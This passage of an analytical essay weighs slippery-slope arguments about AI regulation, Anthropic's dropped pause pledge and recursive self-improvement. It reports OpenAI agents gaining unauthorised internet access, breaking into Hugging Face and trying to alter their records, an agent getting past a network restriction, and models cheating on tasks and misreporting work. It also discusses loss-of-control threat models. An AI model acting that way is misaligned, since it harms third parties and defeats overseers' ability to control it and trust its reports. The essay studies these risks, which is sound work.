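American politicians are having a similar argument about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze on such laws in a draft House bill. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court to strike down state measures. The lawmakers described a mechanism, but nobody can test their prediction until Congress passes an override.

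So far, the proposals in Congress have become narrower. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published a revised outline that would leave stricter state laws in force.

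In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main attempts to override state law has been a statute.

Federal pressure may still have weakened some laws. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it died in the Senate. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over a 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled.

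Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law despite an industry request for a veto. Fiefia has since unseated a state senator in a primary, winning 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce his bill.

Most of these steps could share a cause, the political majority of the day, even if none of them led to the next. The same administration issued the order, proposed a light national standard and opposed the Utah bill. The elections of November 2026 allow a test of this explanation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress, and that over half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. If the majority matters most, Congress should become more protective of state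 laws from January 2027. If the earlier attempts have made a broad override of those laws seem normal, even a Democratic Congress may pass one.

Other governments have been adding duties. Anthropic notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In 2026 the EU postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, but in August its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect. These laws are a partial stopping point. Where one applies, a company that drops a voluntary pledge to pause must still publish a framework, although the framework could be weak.

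### From weaker promises to weaker precautions

Dropping a promise doesn't necessarily change what a company does, but the old policy probably improved Anthropic's precautions. The company says the policy prompted it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz fears that staff will do less of this work now that they no longer face the threat of a compulsory pause.

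Anthropic's actions since February 2026 give little support to that fear. One of its new public, nonbinding goals was to build an internal method of finding ways past its filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of outside bug bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, almost three months early. This evidence is useful but limited, because Anthropic chose the goal and reported its own success.

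In November Anthropic also postponed training its next model by about six weeks to improve security and safety, though its policy doesn't seem to have required the delay. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, chief executive Dario Amodei said no particular security or safety problem had prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so caution doesn't always lower a company's share price.

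By contrast, the old pledge doesn't appear to have forced a pause in the two and a half years that Anthropic kept it. It may still have been useful, since a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. The delay came after a summer of serious incidents in the industry, which might have led Anthropic to act under either policy. But the delay counts against the claim that a company without a binding pledge will inevitably put speed first.

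A strict pledge can also weaken precautions, because when compliance is very expensive, a company is tempted to define the requirements so that they are easy to meet. Anthropic says it could have done this with its higher safety levels, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. To judge the net effect, an outside reviewer would need to compare similar models before and after the change, including how long Anthropic tested them, how many known problems remained at release, and how often managers overruled safety staff.

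### From weaker precautions to catastrophe

Even if every developer had weakened its precautions, that alone wouldn't show that a catastrophe would follow. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main pathways to human extinction, and each needs its own evidence.

The first pathway is accident or misuse. For a weaker filter to cause a catastrophe in this way, someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to get help from the model that they couldn't easily get elsewhere, then produce and release a pathogen that spreads widely. The ambiguous laboratory results that Anthropic describes concern whether the model gives that kind of help. They are a reason for caution, but they don't establish how much difference the filter makes.

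In the second pathway, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and people can't correct it. Testing could reveal such goals before release, so weaker testing could plausibly make this outcome more likely. But the argument also depends on how capable the system is and whether anyone could stop it. AI models broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026, which shows that safeguards can fail, but not that relaxing a pledge caused the failures or that a failure of that kind would become a catastrophe.

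Informed people disagree sharply about this link. Koçak and colleagues compare the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear alongside each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that permanently controlling a self-modifying superintelligence is impossible, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure. Knowing whether companies are loosening their rules would not help determine which of them is right.

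The effect of a single relaxation also depends on how far it spreads. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a severe failure in a given year. The chance of at least one failure is about 4.9 per cent. If weaker precautions double the risk at one developer, the total rises to 5.9 per cent. If all five weaken their precautions in the same way, it rises to 9.6 per cent. In this invented example, most of the added risk depends on the warning's claim that others will follow.

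The verdicts below are inferences from the evidence above. None of the people or organisations named here has endorsed them.

| Link | Verdict | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's change leads other developers to loosen their commitments | Plausible but untested | A rival weakens a commitment and relies on Anthropic's example |
| Anthropic's change leads to further loosening at Anthropic | Plausible but untested | Later revisions remove safeguards more often than they add them |
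| Looser commitments lead to weaker precautions | Unsupported so far | Outside reviewers find shorter tests or more unresolved problems than before |
| Weaker precautions lead to a catastrophe | Plausible but untested | Studies show that the missing safeguards would have stopped a realistic route to mass harm |

### The mirror argument

Opponents of regulation warn of a slide in the other direction. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that once there is a system for restricting even the worst AI output, government agencies and pressure groups will inevitably demand ever more censorship. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned more modestly in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules could drive some services out of states where compliance becomes too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists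 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Neither explains how today's safety laws would lead to the end of open development, in which developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) for anyone to use. A full version of the argument would have three links: a modest duty, such as publishing a safety plan, leads to stricter ones; stricter duties make open development impossible; and governments then use their new powers to control what people can do or say with AI.

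The start of this chain has better evidence than the start of the warning about Anthropic. Both Anthropic and GovAI say that the companies' voluntary frameworks helped shape the laws in California, New York and the EU. Frameworks can have this effect because legislators can more easily require a document that companies already publish. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei now wants to go further and has called for regulators who could block both a model's release and its training.

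But growing concern about AI could have produced both the early rules and the calls for stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the trade group's 2025 figures as 1,134 state AI bills introduced and 131 enacted. These figures measure how active the states were, but they also don't show whether one law led to another. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one, so a first rule doesn't inevitably lead to stricter ones.

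Schruers does have a mechanism for his own claim. He says some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others limit the personal information they can keep to do so. A list of services that had left a state for this reason would be good evidence. His group's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much less relevant. It depends on the group's assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI and doesn't measure whether rules lead to more rules.

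Current proposals would affect few developers, because both the FRONTIER Act and Fiefia's bill cover only those that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Fiefia's bill applied its heaviest duties only to companies earning at least $500 million a year. Developers above the computing threshold could still publish their weights under a law that only required them to publish a safety plan and report incidents.

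Open developers might not be able to comply with a stricter law. Anthropic recommends that, for models with certain dangerous abilities, all leading developers should have to make a strong case that stolen weights wouldn't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. A developer that gives its weights away can't rely on security to make that case, so it would have to show that the model was safe in anybody's hands. If legislators adopted this recommendation, they could end open development of the most capable models without voting to ban it. Open development of smaller models would be at risk only if legislators also lowered the threshold for coverage, or if cheaper computing brought many more developers above it.

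The last link, to oppressive control, has much less support. Andreessen's mechanism concerns rules about what AI systems may say, and a duty to report incidents gives officials no power over that. A regulator able to block models could abuse that power, for example by punishing a company whose politics it disliked, but this is a reason to limit the regulator's discretion and let companies appeal to a court. The Pentagon pressured Anthropic as a customer and didn't need an AI safety law to do it. A government that wanted to control AI companies would therefore still have other ways to do so if modest rules were refused.

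These verdicts use the same standard and are also inferences:

| Link | Verdict | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest rules lead to stricter ones | Supported for voluntary frameworks that became legal duties to publish; plausible but untested beyond that | Legislators who first opposed stricter duties accept them because the modest ones exist |
| Stricter rules end open development | Plausible but untested, and only for the most capable models | A developer withholds weights it had planned to publish and gives a legal duty as the reason |
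| The rules lead to oppressive control | Unsupported | Officials use powers from an AI safety law to suppress lawful speech or punish critics |

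## Worked case: small increases in AI capability

Developers usually improve AI models in small steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7. The slippery-slope warning is that each such step, though it looks harmless, helps to produce the next, until AI systems improve too fast for people to control them.

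Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give one of the fullest versions. The 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The chain they describe has five steps:

1. Developers build models that are better at coding and research.
2. They hand more of their own research to these models.
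3. The models help to build better successors, which do research faster still. Eventually years of progress take months or less, which Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion.
4. People can no longer supervise the systems or stop them.
5. The systems cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction.

Chan and colleagues present the last two steps as serious risks, not certainties. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, prepare ways to slow it down, and get ready for the effects. They don't conclude that developers should refuse the next small improvement. An intelligence explosion could also bring medical cures years or decades sooner. The conclusion that someone should refuse the first step is therefore a reconstruction, and it needs the extra premise that refusing would prevent the rest.

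### A slide without a sudden break

Other researchers describe a slide that needs no sudden jump in AI capability. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, institutions have less reason to serve people and people have less power to object, even if no AI system rebels. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption weaken society until it can't survive a shock it once would have.

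The two versions meet different premises of Walton's scheme.

| Walton's premise | Intelligence explosion | Gradual slide |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is considering a first step | Met: a developer decides whether to build or use a better model | Doubtful: millions of people and firms decide separately |
| The step leads to further steps | Claimed, because AI helps to build its successors | Claimed, because people come to rely on AI |
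| Part of the sequence is a grey zone | Met: the process could sustain itself before anyone notices | Met: no single replacement of a worker or official marks the boundary |
| The agent can stop at first | Met: developers have paused training | Partly met: each firm can stop, but it can't stop the others |
| After some point the agent can't stop | Claimed, because AI outpaces human supervision | Claimed, because people lose the power to reverse the change |
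| The final outcome is a catastrophe | Met | Met, if the loss of power is permanent or society collapses |

The gradual slide would fail van der Burg's test, which requires similar actions by the same person or institution. This matters in practice because advice to refuse the first step is useful only to someone whose refusal could affect the outcome. A firm that declines to replace its accountants with AI has almost no effect on whether a government still depends on its citizens. The advice makes more sense when it concerns a law that covers many firms.

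Kasirzadeh's version also needs evidence that the smaller harms cause one another. Ten equal leaks can sink a boat even if none causes another, but plugging one then stops only a tenth of the water. Harms that add up in this way each need their own remedy. If AI-driven manipulation makes it harder for voters to agree on rules against surveillance, however, the harms form a chain, and preventing the manipulation does more good because it also helps limit surveillance.

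So far there is little sign that the economy has stopped needing people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This suggests that most firms are still near the top of the slope, if there is one. But a survey of past effects can't rule out later ones, and the executives expected modest gains in the next three years.

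### How much AI research AI already does

The companies that build AI have gone much further than most firms in delegating work to it. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though these can't yet design and develop their own successors without people. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. collected most of the figures below, and the last comes from Epoch AI.

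| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI's share of its approved code | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80 per cent in May 2026 |
| Anthropic, using its own models as raters | Share of its research and development that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision | 1 per cent in March 2026, 26 per cent in August |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 50 per cent for models released in 2025, 64 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
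| Anthropic's staff, about themselves | Gain in productivity from using Claude | About fourfold |
| METR, in a survey of technical workers | Self-reported gain in productivity from AI | 1.4 to 2 times |
| OpenAI | Share of its research compute (computing power) spent on AI coding | Grew 100-fold in six months, to July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Best score on its capabilities index | Rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024 |

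These figures are strong evidence that better models do more of the work, but weaker evidence about how much faster that work leads to better models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so part of the delay has moved from writing code to reviewing it. Models still cheat on tasks and misreport their work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

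Anthropic argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. This is a good reason to want the companies' data, but it also means outsiders depend on businesses that profit from looking advanced. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the available information as patchy and voluntarily released, and calls for more systematic collection.

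Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI's help to researchers would have to be roughly ten times greater to double the pace of progress. So Anthropic had not found a twofold acceleration from this source, let alone a sustained one.

The Redwood post disputes the conversion. It estimates that progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast, and that a 40-fold acceleration would do much more than double it. If the fourfold gain that staff reported were a true fourfold acceleration, progress would already have nearly doubled, but the post's title casts doubt on that gain. A survey of researchers can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how much each extra hour of research adds to the next model.

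### Compute as a common cause

Developers have been buying more chips and hiring more people throughout this period. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, while staff numbers at leading developers have recently doubled or tripled each year. This growth could produce a series of better models even if no model helped to build the next. Investment would then be a common cause of all the steps, and refusing one model would not prevent its successors.

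Changing one factor and leaving the other alone would reveal a causal link. Suppose developers stopped using AI in their research but kept buying chips at the same rate. Progress would slow if AI is speeding up research, but would continue as before if investment explains everything. Now suppose they kept using AI but bought no more chips. If investment drives progress, progress would fall to whatever human researchers could add with the existing machines, but if AI improves AI, it could continue.

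Nobody has run either experiment across the industry. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a smaller one, in which a company gives its research teams random amounts of labour and compute. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would be guesses, but they would at least separate the effects of labour and compute, which have grown together.

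A steady rise in Epoch's index can't show how much of the progress comes from AI systems doing research. If the best score rises by 15 points in each of three years, larger computers and more staff might account for the whole rise every year. Or they might add 15 points in the first year, 12 in the second and 9 in the third, because discoveries get harder, while AI systems doing research add 0, 3 and 6. The graph is the same straight line in both cases. Without AI doing research in the third year, the score would still rise by 15 points that year in the first case, but by only 9 in the second.

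A sudden rise is ambiguous too. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch dates a new, faster trend from early 2024, but that a more recent jump in results on long tasks might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers can't sustain. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) concludes more generally from a mathematical model that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvements are amplifying themselves. Heavy spending can produce rapid progress without amplification, and amplification can start too slowly to notice.

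Compute is partly a mediator as well as a common cause, because better models bring in revenue and investment, which the developer spends on chips to train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues say that such effects within AI firms are "self-evidently already occurring", although investors still provide most of the money. A study that compared only developers with equal compute would therefore remove some of the effect it was meant to measure. The warning could also come true through funding, since refusing a profitable model would leave less money for its successor.

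### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up AI research without causing an explosion. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the feedback is too weak to amplify itself, but AI still reaches a chosen level of capability in about 21 years instead of 24. His figures are illustrative, not forecasts. To argue that faster research will lead to an explosion, one needs the stronger claim that AI will keep speeding up its own progress even if people add no more staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

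Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. An increase in efficiency of about 2.7 times has added roughly 6.5 points to the index. For acceleration to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. On this calculation, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

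Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain over those points is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. To meet the 15 per cent condition, the total gain would have had to be about ninefold. They also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, it was only about 4 per cent a point.

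This is the best available evidence that the feedback did not sustain itself over that period, but it depends on uncertain assumptions. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been 19 per cent a point, well above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent if nothing else changed. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, as OpenAI's heavy use of AI coding suggests, and this would raise the threshold again.

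Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Their calculation depends on *r*, a measure of the benefit of extra research labour relative to the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality comes faster than the last. The average of estimates from three areas of AI research is about 1.4. At that value, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take about 3.4 and 2.6 months, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. If *r* were 0.8, the three doublings would take about 4.5, 5.2 and 6 months, and progress would gradually slow.

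Two of the three estimates have uncertainty ranges that include 0.8. They also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this confounding would make *r* look too high. Omitting other factors, such as improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, could make it look too low.

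The confounding matters most if better algorithms need larger computers to work. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and compute. If compute stays at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If capability were simply quality multiplied by compute, quality of 1,000 would raise capability to 10,000. Past data in which compute and algorithms grew together might fit either formula, but software alone could produce an explosion in capability only under the second.

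Tasks that AI does badly are another limit. If two processes each use half of a developer's compute and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to a tenth, the total falls only to 55 per cent of its original level. Even if that process needed no compute, the total would fall only to half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that stall when an unimproved part becomes the bottleneck. They also think AI progress may accelerate on tasks with quick, clear results, such as optimising code, before it does on the wider range of tasks that matter to the economy.

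AI could, however, supply many more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if systems of that quality needed no more compute than today's. That many researchers might find ways round some bottlenecks, for example by designing experiments that need less compute. But they may also duplicate one another's work or wait for the same machines. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) finds it still unclear how well existing self-improvement loops can make frontier research more efficient.

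Forecasts differ depending on the event they cover. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a chance of over 60 per cent that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. This could happen without an explosion, because a model might train a successor no faster than people do. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Highly accurate forecasters gave 8 per cent.

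### Whether people could still stop

Faster progress leads to a loss of control only if supervision fails to keep up. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why it might fail to. People who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the skill to fix them. AI systems can help supervise other AI systems, but nobody knows how to make this reliable. A system with harmful goals could also pass them on to the successors it helps build. The Decoder reports that Anthropic similarly fears that rare faults could become more frequent and less understood from one generation to the next.

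None of Carlsmith's six premises requires progress to speed up, so people could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. Faster progress makes this more likely because it leaves less time to respond. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests began to coordinate. They obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. About a week after the attack, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. If progress were ten times as fast, AI would advance as much in that week as it now does in ten.

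The incident is direct evidence that agents can escape their limits and try to hide it, but weaker evidence that people are losing control altogether, because OpenAI did contain the agents. METR investigated and judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Agents can cause damage without a desire for power, but a system pursuing a score may be easier to stop than one that plans to avoid being stopped.

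Developers also showed in 2026 that they could halt their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got past a restriction on internet access. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is another example.

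So developers can still stop, and the control premise holds for now. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case, because internal tests found the fault before the public release. OpenAI's training pauses are less reassuring, because they followed failures. A failure can prompt a developer to stop only if someone notices it and it is small enough to survive. The pauses also happened while people still directed most of the research, so they can't show what a company would do once it relied on AI both to run its research and to judge whether that research was safe.

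A pause may also set a developer back further as progress speeds up. Today, a developer that stops training for two weeks loses two weeks of progress. If progress were ten times as fast, it would lose the equivalent of 20 weeks at the current pace. A developer that feared losing its lead would then have a stronger reason to carry on. This is a driver in Walton's sense, because it makes stopping harder as the chain continues. It would be much weaker if rivals had to stop too, because it depends on competition.

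Some critics of warnings about AI reply that people will have many chances to intervene before a system becomes dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It is a good answer when each new model takes months to build and somebody tests it before use. It is less convincing if AI systems improve continuously inside a company, or if nobody can tell which checkpoint is the last. CSET warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and Burtsev's result about slow beginnings supports this. The argument therefore holds only if someone sets the checkpoints beforehand and says what result would halt the work.

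The final link also needs a reason why an uncontrolled system would do enormous harm. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. A system far more capable than people might then successfully resist correction. But the argument assumes that the system pursues its goal persistently and across many situations. A system that escaped its limits during one task and then stopped would be dangerous but would not threaten humanity.

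Present evidence can't settle the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy over this link, because they disagree about systems that don't yet exist. Koçak and colleagues report that LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy adds that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code elsewhere, and no guarantee about its behaviour would cover those parts.

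As before, the verdicts are inferences from the evidence above.

| Link | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Better models do more AI research | Supported, mainly by developers' own figures | Independent auditors find that people still do most of the work counted as Claude's |
| AI research by AI speeds up progress | Plausible, with some evidence, but the size is unknown | Teams with the same compute progress no faster when they use better models |
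| The speed-up becomes self-sustaining | Plausible but untested; probably not true of the period to mid-2026 | Progress keeps accelerating while staff and compute stay fixed |
| Fast progress leads to a loss of control | Plausible but untested | Supervisors reliably catch faults as AI does more of the research, or repeatedly fail to |
| Loss of control leads to catastrophe | Plausible but untested | Tests show whether capable systems persistently resist correction across many tasks |
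| Growing reliance on AI gradually disempowers people | Plausible but untested, with little sign of it in most firms | Institutions that replace people with AI become less responsive to them |

### What one developer's restraint would change

Anthropic supports having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It says a slowdown or pause would give society and safety research time to catch up, according to Scientific American. But it also argues that a pause by one laboratory would only change which laboratory leads, The Next Web reports. Anthropic therefore wants an arrangement among several developers in several countries, with a way for each to check that the others have stopped.

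This argument is strong if investment drives progress everywhere. If the leading developer stops when its closest rival is three months behind, the rival will reach the same capability at most three months later than the leader would have. The delay may still be useful if the leader spends it finding a fault and tells its rivals, but the money, chips and competition that would produce the next model remain.

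However, one developer's restraint may have a larger effect if developers learn from one another. Burtsev measures the feedback with a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. The combined number for several developers can exceed 1 even when each developer's own number is below 1, because an improvement at one helps the others through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs.

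Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and another 0.4 from the other's, for a total of 1.1. If one stops both its research and its contribution to the other, the remaining developer's number falls to 0.7 and the amplification ends. With five developers, each getting 0.7 from its own work and 0.12 from each of the others, the total is 1.18, and if one stops, the other four still have 1.06. These figures are invented, but they show why Anthropic's claim depends on how many serious competitors there are and how much they learn from each other. Stopping would also have less effect if the paused company's researchers left to join its rivals.

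Coordinated pacing would act on the common cause. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a set period, requiring adequate safety measures before development continues, and preparing ways to pause particular research in data centres. If every leading developer faced the same limits, a developer could stop without handing the lead to a rival. The limits would slow progress whether or not each model helped to build the next, so governments could act before settling that question.

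They would have to settle it to choose the right limit. A cap on new chips works well if progress depends on growing compute, but less well if AI can keep improving itself on the chips a developer already owns. In Burtsev's basic model, less compute slows progress but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. To lower that number, a regulator would have to restrict how developers use AI in research, for example by requiring people to review improvements before they go into the next model. If the reproduction number is 1.2 when half of each potential gain reaches the next model, a review that lets through only a third of each gain would lower the number to 0.8.

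Coordination also has drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse poorly designed powers by slowing every company except a favoured one, and that delay would postpone the benefits of AI. An agreement that one country secretly broke might also leave the others worse off than if they had made none. These are reasons to start work early on ways to check compliance, while a pause would still set developers back by only weeks of ordinary progress.
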